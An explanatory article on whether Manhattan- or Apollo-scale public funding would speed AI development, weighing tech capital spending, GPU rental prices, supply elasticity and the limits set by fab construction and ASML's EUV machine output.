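# What unlimited funding would do to the pace of AI and chip development

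## What AI development costs now, and what a military-scale budget would add

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training. During training, large numbers of specialised chips process huge amounts of text, images and computer code, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Developers have made models more capable by using more chips, better chips and better methods. Because all of this costs money, some people propose that a government speed up AI development by funding it as the United States funded the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put people on the Moon. Whether that would work depends on how much the industry already spends, what additional money would buy, and how long suppliers would take to deliver it.

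### What the money buys

The largest expense is compute, the amount of calculation available for training, testing and running models. Companies pay for it in the form of specialised chips, data centres and electric power (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). The equipment costs more than the buildings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the big cloud companies' spending.

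Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, giving an unusually clear view of how one developer divides its compute. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of this went into training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and at most 27% into serving paying customers. Research and development spending also includes researchers' salaries, but most of it goes to compute, so much of any increase in the research budget would go to chips.

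Money spent on AI passes through many firms before it produces a trained model. The AI company signs a contract for computing capacity, often with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, and the provider orders processors from a designer such as Nvidia. The designer books production at a fab, a factory that makes chips, where machines print the circuits of many chips at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon. Other firms make the memory, join it to the processors and assemble the servers, while builders put up a data centre and connect it to a power supply. Researchers then use some of the machines for experiments, which are smaller training runs that test a change in the method or the data. After that, they use a large block of machines for one long run, which produces the model. Lead time is the time between ordering something and having it in use. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months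 ahead, and a fab or a large power station takes years.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives figures for calculating how much computation a dollar buys. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar of its price. A training run gets about 40% of that peak rate in practice, so over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) a dollar of hardware delivers roughly 7.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so repeating it in 100 days would occupy about $280 million worth of H100s. Grok 3, the largest run known to Berg and Ho in mid-2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy about $5.3 billion worth. They assume that newer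 chips give about 30% more computation per dollar each year.

These sums are the price of the machines, which outlast the run. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so a 100-day run uses up about a twentieth of their life. The industry's yearly spending likewise adds to a stock of reusable machines, and is far more than any single model costs.

### What companies spent in 2026

Capital spending is money that a company puts into lasting assets such as data centres, chips and factories. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) puts the largest technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta, and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Without SpaceX, Fitzgerald's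 total for the other four companies is $720–740 billion. Those four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds the software and cloud company Oracle and reports $230.4 billion for the five companies' latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier.

Not all of this spending is on AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Some of the additional spending also covers higher prices rather than more chips. Meta attributed one of its increases this year partly to more expensive components, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

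The companies have said they will spend more in 2027, but most have not given figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX's figure is $278 billion for its Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. The five companies that PYMNTS follows spent $31.8 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in, and 52% of the fund managers whom Bank of America surveyed in November expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months.

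OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity. OpenAI spent $34 billion in total in 2025, against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In a July 2026 presentation, it planned to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, an average of $171 billion a year. In February it had told investors about $600 billion, but the two totals may not cover the same things, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI also expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That figure is its total spending minus its income, so its compute bill may be well above or below it.

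Anthropic's bill is smaller but growing fast. It incurred another $5 billion of computing costs in the third quarter, on top of the $8.95 billion in the first half, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). By November it also had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy future output, and it lets a supplier expand without bearing the risk that demand falls. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity. But either side can end its contract of up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business on 90 days' notice after the early months of 2027.

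Adding these bills to the large companies' capital spending would count much of the money twice. When Anthropic pays Amazon or Google for compute, it is renting machines that those companies have already counted as capital spending.

### Past programmes and present budgets

The usual way to compare programmes from different decades is by their share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. This share indicates how much of the economy's labour and material a programme took up, which an adjustment for consumer prices does not. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP at its peak and NASA in the Apollo years at 0.8%. They convert these shares to $122 billion and $244 billion of 2025 GDP. Both conversions imply a GDP of about $30.5 trillion, which the table uses for the present-day rows.

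Quiroz-Gutierrez puts US defence spending at roughly $1 trillion in the current fiscal year, a rounded press figure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles the standard international series, counted about $2.7 trillion of military spending worldwide in 2024. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) records $79 billion of defence spending, or about 37% of GDP, in fiscal 1944, at the height of the Second World War.

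| Spending | Amount a year, at the size of today's economy | Compared with US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion | 0.4% | Berg and Ho |
| NASA in the Apollo years, peak year | $244 billion | 0.8% | Berg and Ho |
| Capital spending of four technology companies, worldwide, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.4% | Fitzgerald |
| The same four plus SpaceX, worldwide, 2026 | up to $828 billion | 2.7% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
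| US defence, current fiscal year | about $1 trillion | 3.3% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Military spending of all countries, 2024 | about $2.7 trillion | 8.9% | SIPRI |
| US defence, fiscal 1944 | about $11 trillion ($79 billion at the time) | 37% | OMB |

The company rows compare worldwide spending with US GDP, so they overstate what the companies spend inside the United States. The comparison with Apollo still holds, because even a third of the $828 billion would exceed $244 billion. Amazon's plan for 2026, at about 0.7% of US GDP, comes close to the Apollo share by itself. The wartime row differs in kind because in 1944 the government rationed consumer goods and directed whole industries to war production, and no AI proposal includes anything similar.

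### Who has proposed a state project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all else a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Berg and Ho examined how large a training run such a project could manage and concluded that it could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years.

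Earlier in 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to appropriate "trillions for chips and power". As a precedent for such speed, he cited the spring of 2020, when Congress committed more than 10% of GDP to the Covid response within weeks. But his main reasons for the project are security against espionage, the question of who should control such a powerful technology, and the dangers of a race between private firms. These reasons don't establish that more money would speed up the research.

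Public funding since then has been much smaller than these ideas envisaged. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, most of it from private investors, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The US Department of Energy has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project and offered its help. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to set up the Genesis Mission, which links the national laboratories' computers and data for AI-assisted science. Congress has so far appropriated far less than the trillions in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

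### Three budget cases

Three sizes of budget cover the range from the historical precedents upwards:

- **Apollo scale:** an extra 0.8% of US GDP each year, about $244 billion.
- **Defence scale:** an extra sum of about one US defence budget each year, roughly $1 trillion.
- **No limit:** the buyer pays any price that brings delivery forward, and stops only where money no longer helps.

All three cases assume that the money arrives suddenly and comes on top of private spending. A real programme of the same nominal size would probably add less, because legislatures rarely act as quickly as they did in 2020, and companies whose cash flow has turned negative might well cut their own plans once a government began to pay.

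The Apollo case would raise the $828 billion of 2026 by about 30%, whereas the defence case would more than double it. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest spenders' total was about $250 billion in 2024, and their plans for 2026 are some $480 billion higher. That is an increase of roughly $240 billion a year, almost exactly one Apollo budget, so the Apollo case would add about as many dollars as one more year of growth at the current rate.

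How much faster AI would then advance depends on the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the present pace. Adding more of any other input would change little. Anthropic told investors that it has consistently worked in conditions where "customer demand exceeds available compute". This doesn't show whether money is the limit, because a company can be short of compute either because it cannot pay for more or because nobody can deliver it. Microsoft's latest forecast is clearer evidence of a supply limit. In October the company cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity that it had meant to pay for this year.

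## How to tell whether money is the limit

When buyers spend more on AI chips, suppliers can deliver more chips, raise prices, or do both. If the extra spending mainly brings more chips, lack of money was holding development back. If it mainly raises prices, suppliers cannot produce more, and a larger budget would increase their profits without adding much compute.

### Prices, quantities and a larger budget

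Economists describe how suppliers respond by the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when its price rises by one percent. Call it e, and suppose that it is the same at every price. Suppliers then deliver a quantity Q at a price P according to

Q = A × P^e

where A stands for everything apart from price that affects supply, such as the number of factories. Total spending S is price times quantity, so S = A × P^(1+e). Solving this for the price gives P = (S/A)^(1/(1+e)). Putting that price back into the first equation shows that the quantity grows in proportion to S^(e/(1+e)), while the price grows in proportion to S^(1/(1+e)). The two exponents add up to one, so whatever part of the extra money does not buy chips goes into the price.

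Suppose spending on chips triples. If the elasticity of supply is 0.2, buyers get 1.2 times as many chips at 2.5 times the price. If it is 1, they get 1.7 times as many at 1.7 times the price. If it is 5, they get 2.5 times as many at only 1.2 times the price.

The same rule applies to the budget cases, in which the technology companies' capital spending would be about 1.3 times (Apollo scale) or 2.2 times (defence scale) its present level. For simplicity, the table assumes all of this spending goes on one product. It gives the quantity bought as a multiple of what buyers would otherwise have got.

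| Supply elasticity | Apollo scale | Defence scale | Tripled spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.50 |

These figures compare a year with the extra money to the same year without it, not to the year before, because new factories and better designs raise A even when the budget stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This does not prove that supply is elastic, since part of the growth comes from better chips and from factories that companies ordered years ago.

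The rule also assumes that sellers charge as much as buyers will pay, and some do not. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, Dylan Patel said that memory makers were raising their prices but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, was not. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. If a seller keeps its price below what buyers would pay, extra money lengthens the queue instead of raising the price, so a test for shortage has to include both.

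### Why supply responds more after five years than after one

In the first year, nearly all AI chips come from existing fabs and machines. Suppliers can run those fabs harder or shift capacity from other products, but Patel thinks most of the easy switching is over, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. A new fab takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. The one-year elasticity is therefore likely to be near the low end of the table for chips and higher for data centres.

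Within five years, companies can build new fabs and their suppliers can expand too, although ASML's output of EUV machines grows slowly even over that period. How much they build depends on how long they expect the demand to last. Patel says that chip suppliers have lived through booms and busts and mostly do not believe the forecasts of AI demand. A supplier has much more reason to build a factory if a buyer makes a long purchase commitment than if the buyer spends the same money on higher prices that the supplier expects to fade. The elasticity therefore depends partly on how the buyer spends.

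### What it costs to rent an older chip

Older chips should become cheaper to rent as new ones arrive, because each generation does more calculation per dollar. If their rents rise instead, renters probably cannot get enough of the new chips. Patel estimated that an Nvidia H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that a contract at about $2 would have been normal in 2024. Based on performance alone, he expected the rent to fall to about $1 an hour in 2026, once Nvidia's Blackwell generation was plentiful, and to $0.70 in 2027, after the next generation, Rubin. Instead, he had seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40. Newer models also get more and better output from the same H100, so each hour on it is worth more to the companies that rent it.

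SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives a longer price series, based on monthly surveys of more than 100 buyers and sellers. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

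Chip rents kept rising through most of 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November. Rents rose more for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites calculations by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 (an H100 with more memory) and 120% for the newer B200. Nebius, which specialises in renting out AI chips, raised its list price for the H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

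These series measure different things, so their levels do not match, and short-term prices swing widely. The H200's price fell from about $7 to $4 an hour within three weeks in May, according to Digital Today, and was back at $6.88 by late November. Not every old chip has become more expensive. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices from October 2024 to November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, but the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The shortage is limited to chips that can run current models well.

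In November there were also signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic reportedly did not plan to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to others at around $5 an hour, below the $6.53 average of recent deals.

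Musk replied that rents were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and were rising for the large connected clusters that companies use for training, according to ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). He is selling that capacity, and the low price for the 50,000 H200s doesn't fit his account well. But analysts at New Street Research also saw no collapse in rents. They thought SpaceX had only brought small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). Even after the cuts, rents were well above their level a year earlier.

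### Profit margins and order queues

If chips are scarce, whoever controls the supply can charge far more than a chip costs to make. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its customers paid about four times what the products cost Nvidia. The margin is weaker evidence of scarcity than the rents, because a company with few strong rivals can keep a high margin even when there are plenty of chips. Nvidia expects its margin to slip to 71–72% in the following quarter while its sales keep growing, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That could mean Nvidia's suppliers are taking a larger share of the profit.

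Server makers' pricing is stronger evidence of a shortage. They regularly raise prices by as much as 45% after a customer has signed, according to a Financial Times report that Omni's *Källor* summarises. Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي* names Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among the sellers, and the trading firms Jane Street, Optiver and Hudson River Trading among the buyers. The buyers accept the increases because computing capacity has become so important to their business. They would be unlikely to do so if another supplier had servers ready to ship at the original price.

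Queues have grown as well. By the end of October, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion for parts and capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. Tom's Hardware attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year contracts for memory, which is especially scarce. A government that offered to guarantee future purchases would be adding to the very large guarantees Nvidia already gives.

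### One company and the whole field

A single laboratory can be short of money even when the whole field is short of chips. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed and one laboratory accounts for 5% of all spending on them. If it doubles its budget while everyone else's stays the same, its share rises to 10/105, or 9.5%, and it gets 1.9 times as many chips as before. Its executives would be right to say that more funding would speed up their work, even though the field as a whole would have no more chips.

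According to Patel, OpenAI ran short of money. It had signed very large contracts for computing capacity, and in the second half of 2025 investors began to doubt that it could pay. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, two of the companies building data centres for it, fell sharply. For about four months suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI because it did not have the money. After it raised $110 billion, the same suppliers were willing to sign again.

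Anthropic had good credit but deliberately signed for less capacity than it thought it could use, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not want to risk bankruptcy if revenue arrived later than expected. Revenue then grew much faster than planned. According to SemiAnalysis, it rose from an annualised $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. Patel estimated that the company would need about four more gigawatts of AI capacity within ten months just to serve new customers, at a rent of roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt.

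Anthropic had to buy that capacity late. It turned to providers it would previously have avoided, competed for older chips as other customers' contracts ran out, and let cloud companies sell access to Claude in return for a share of the revenue. OpenAI had locked in most of its compute for five years at earlier prices. Even so, Patel expected both companies to end 2026 with roughly five to six gigawatts, with OpenAI slightly ahead. If he was right, Anthropic's caution mainly cost it money, because it could still outbid other renters. Its $900.9 billion in commitments by November suggests it is no longer as cautious.

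Google had plenty of money but could not get enough chips. According to Patel, when it asked TSMC for more production in late 2025, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. He said he had pieced together part of Google's story from data on factory orders. His firm sells research to investors and helps AI companies find chips to rent, which gives it unusually good access to the market but also a commercial interest in people believing that compute is scarce. The Google case is still the most useful of the three for judging a state programme, which would have good credit from the start and would face the same sold-out factories.

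### Crowding out

Crowding out happens when public spending takes goods or workers away from private buyers instead of adding to the total. The price-and-quantity rule gives an estimate of how large this effect could be. In the first year of the Apollo case, with an elasticity of 0.2 and assuming private companies keep their dollar budgets unchanged, total spending rises by 30%, the quantity of chips by about 4%, and the price by about 24%. Private companies can then afford only about 80% of the chips they would otherwise have bought. The government gets a quantity equal to 24% of the original market, and roughly four fifths of it comes from other buyers. With an elasticity of 5, only about 15% of the government's chips would come from other buyers.

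Private buyers already crowd each other out in this way. AI companies have been renewing their leases on old H100s and H200s, and SemiAnalysis points out that this keeps the chips off the market where smaller firms rent for one to three years. A US export rule had the reverse effect. In November 2026 the government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, and Asian data centres began offering the capacity to American customers. The rent for a B300, a newer Blackwell chip, then fell 7% in under a month, after rising from $4.55 to $7.72 an hour in about a year, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Removing one group of buyers lowered the rent for everyone else without any increase in chip production.

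Moving chips between buyers can still speed up AI research, depending on who loses them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest went partly to AI research at Google and Meta, but also to many uses that do little for research, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people. A programme that took chips from those uses could give leading researchers much more compute even if total supply did not change. At the extreme, giving the three companies all the world's AI compute would have multiplied theirs by three to five. If the government instead outbid the leading laboratories for chips, it would mostly move their work into a state project. Outbidding them for researchers could have the same effect, and would drive up researchers' pay.

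### The case that capital is still the limit

Many of the companies that build and rent out data centres think money is a bigger problem than chips. *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article published by The Information, reports a discussion with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. According to the article, a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost $50 billion, and McKinsey projects demand for up to 156 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, which would take about $7 trillion of investment. Lenders hesitate because chips may last only about six years and because they think a few giant companies provide most of the demand.

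All three firms need to borrow, so they have reason to stress the shortage of capital, but some of their executives' remarks cast doubt on it. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said that capital markets will always finance a project backed by a contract with a creditworthy customer. Nebius could borrow against Meta's credit because Meta had agreed to buy any capacity that Nebius failed to sell. Lambda's finance chief, Charles Fisher, called the difficulty "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", since sites, customers and loans all have to be ready at the right time. These remarks suggest that the problem is less a shortage of money in the financial system than smaller firms' lack of guarantees. A government could supply such guarantees cheaply, and more companies could then compete for chips, though someone would still have to make the chips.

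The argument is stronger for suppliers. A memory maker or fab owner that doubts demand will last may decide not to expand, even though it could borrow the money. A guaranteed buyer could change that decision, so public money might add little capacity in the first year but a good deal after several years.

SemiAnalysis also reports that early in 2026, server makers raised their prices so much that some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new installations, because the expected returns no longer justified the investment. More or cheaper capital would have kept those projects going. But if other customers bought the servers instead, the extra capital would only have changed who owned them, without increasing total compute.

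Sudden changes in funding are the best way to decide between the two views, because they change how much money buyers have while the factories stay the same. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI raised its $110 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion. H100 rents rose by almost 40% between October and March, and SemiAnalysis lists the new funding among the causes. That is what one would expect if supply could not respond quickly. But customers' use of Claude and of freely available models was also rising fast, so this isn't a clean test of the effect of funding.

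A credit squeeze would also test whether money is the limit. If lenders pulled back and chips sat idle because AI companies wanted them but could not pay, capital would clearly be the limit. If richer buyers took the chips at once, the limit would be supply. The unsold servers of November 2026 could become such a test, but the new export rule had just pushed Chinese renters out of the market, which alone could explain some of the surplus. Falling rents for large training clusters of the newest chips would be stronger evidence that capital is the limit, if laboratories still reported a shortage of compute at the time.

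## Lithography machines and chip factories

Google could have paid for far more chips in 2026 than TSMC could supply. To make more, TSMC would have needed another factory, already equipped and running well, and would have had to start building it in about 2023. A government with a large budget today would face the same kind of wait. The length of that wait depends on how fast chipmakers can build factories and how many lithography machines the Dutch company ASML can deliver.

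### From an order to a working fab

An order for processors goes first to existing fabs. There, Patel says, each wafer passes through thousands of steps that add or remove material. A wafer of the 3-nanometre generation, which carries Nvidia's Rubin processors, needs about 70 patterns printed on top of one another. (Chipmakers name each generation of their process after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process.) Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells, print the 20 finest patterns, and older types of machine print the rest.

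When the existing fabs are full, the chipmaker has to build another, which takes two to three years. Samsung's plans at Yongin in South Korea fit that range. The company meant to break ground in October 2026 and start operating the fab in 2029, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). TSMC hopes to be faster where it already has fabs. In October it said it would add another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and reach volume production there in the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026). That is less than two years after the announcement, though TSMC may have prepared the site beforehand.

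Chipmakers order their machines while the factory is going up, usually 18 months to two years before delivery, so the machines that arrived in late 2026 mostly reflect what chipmakers expected in 2025. ASML builds and tests each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes, and then reassembles and retests it, which Patel says takes many months. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by October 2026, but TSMC does not expect high-volume production there until the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

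The fab then has to reach a good yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A fault at any step can ruin a chip, and engineers find the faults by running wafers, measuring them and adjusting the machines. TSMC allows about a year for this with an entirely new process. It plans trial production of its next generation, A14, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Output also builds up slowly after volume production starts. TSMC's 2-nanometre process reached that stage in late 2025, but it made up only 3% of the company's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). A new fab that copies a proven process should ramp up faster.

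These lead times overlap because the machines are on order during construction. A company that chose a new site at the start of 2027 could expect to produce large numbers of wafers around 2030. With a prepared site and machines already on order, it might reach that volume in late 2028 or 2029.

### How an EUV machine works

Before printing, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The machine shines light onto a mask, which works as a stencil for one layer of the chip, and projects a small image of it onto the wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs it, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors instead of lenses.

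EUV light comes from drops of molten tin. A laser hits each falling drop three times. The first two pulses spread the drop into the right shape, and the third heats it so strongly that it gives off the light. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes this light source.

The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Patel thinks each machine has about 18, all coated with many extremely thin layers. A small defect in a layer or in the curve of a mirror spoils the image. Sixty machines a year would need about 1,100 mirrors, and 110 machines about 2,000. These numbers are too small for mass production, so the work stays close to a craft. Patel guesses fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it, and says newcomers cannot learn it quickly.

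Two platforms, called stages, carry the mask and the wafer. They slide in opposite directions while the machine scans a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, then stop and move to the next field. They accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity. Each new layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, and because the errors of all the parts add up, most parts have to be accurate to less than 1 nanometre.

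Patel estimates that ASML's supply chain, including its suppliers' suppliers, has more than ten thousand companies. ASML can deliver more machines only if all the companies that make scarce parts expand, so the slowest of them limits how fast output can grow. Money can pay for new workshops, but the people in them still need years of practice. Money also could not quickly create a competitor to ASML. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to bring it into mass production. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to make them in large numbers.

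### How many machines a gigawatt needs

A gigawatt of AI capacity means the chips and data centres that together draw one gigawatt of power. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of the 3-nanometre generation, 6,000 of the 5-nanometre generation and 170,000 wafers of memory. The 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million EUV passes, at 20 per wafer, and all the wafers together need about 2 million. If the 5-nanometre wafers also need about 20 passes each, the memory wafers account for the remaining 780,000, which is between four and five per wafer and nearly two fifths of the total.

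Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time. In a year it then makes

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes

and 2 million passes take about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. In March 2026 he counted 250 to 300 EUV machines in the world's fabs and expected about 700 by 2030. If all of them served AI, they could make chips for about 200 gigawatts a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a gigawatt a week by then, or about a quarter of that total.

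ASML (2026) rates its current model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 wafers an hour, three times the speed given above. At that rate, a machine would make 1.8 million passes a year, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could supply more than 600 gigawatts a year.

Much of the gap arises because machines in a real fab run slower than their rated speed. The rating is based on a standard amount of light per wafer, but the finest layers often need more, so the wafer has to stay under the beam longer. A stronger light source shortens that time. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source and expects to reach 330 wafers an hour by 2031. Machines also lose time running test wafers and waiting for earlier steps. Many of the machines in use are old, and Patel says the first ones were much slower. He also says he left future gains in speed out of his calculation to keep it simple. His estimate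 of 200 gigawatts is therefore probably too low for 2030, but 600 would require every machine in the world to run like a new one in ideal conditions.

Even by Patel's cautious figures, the 250 to 300 machines in place in early 2026 could have made chips for about 80 gigawatts a year, four times the 20 gigawatts he expected companies to add in the United States that year. But most of those machines were making chips for phones, PCs and other products, or were in fabs that could not switch to AI chips immediately. Space and output in fabs suited to AI chips were therefore the main limit on production in 2026. Patel expects the supply of ASML's machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029.

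The price of EUV machines hardly matters to buyers of AI capacity. ASML took in $4.59 billion for 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or about $270 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The 3.4 machines needed to make a gigawatt's worth of AI chips each year thus cost less than $1 billion, while one gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion. The machines also last a decade or more, so doubling their price would barely affect the cost of AI capacity.

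### How ASML's limit moved

ASML shipped 44 EUV machines in 2025. In March 2026 Patel expected about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027, and only a little over 100 a year by 2030, even if suppliers expanded very aggressively. By July, ASML's plans had overtaken him. ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 machines in 2026, intended to raise capacity by about 30% in 2027, and was studying another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML would pass the level that Patel expected for 2030 two years early. (All these figures are for the standard type of EUV machine, without the newer and more expensive "High-NA" type.)

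ASML is getting most of this extra output by building machines faster in its existing clean rooms. It is cutting the time to build and test a machine there from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. If each machine spends that much less time in the clean room, the same space can produce about 38–47% more machines a year. Two successive 30% increases compound to 69%, so the shorter build time would account for more than half of the planned growth. ASML also tests less and has moved some clean-room space from research and development to production. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that neither increase needed new clean rooms, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

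Some of ASML's room for growth dates from the Covid boom. At the peak, ASML could meet only about half of its customers' demand, and it then prepared an expansion that it could start when needed, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. It decided to use this reserve because it had better evidence that demand would last. AI companies had signed long-term agreements with the chipmakers, who then gave ASML forecasts reaching several years ahead. ASML began preparing for 110 machines before it had orders for all of them.

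Wafer capacity is also growing faster than the number of machines. The new machines of 2027 will be faster on average than those of 2026, so 30% more of them will add about 45% more wafer capacity, according to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen. The next model, due in early 2027, should handle 260 wafers an hour. ASML can also speed up machines already in fabs, often with only a software change. If upgrades made 300 machines 10% faster, they would add as much capacity as 30 new machines, without the wait for a new building.

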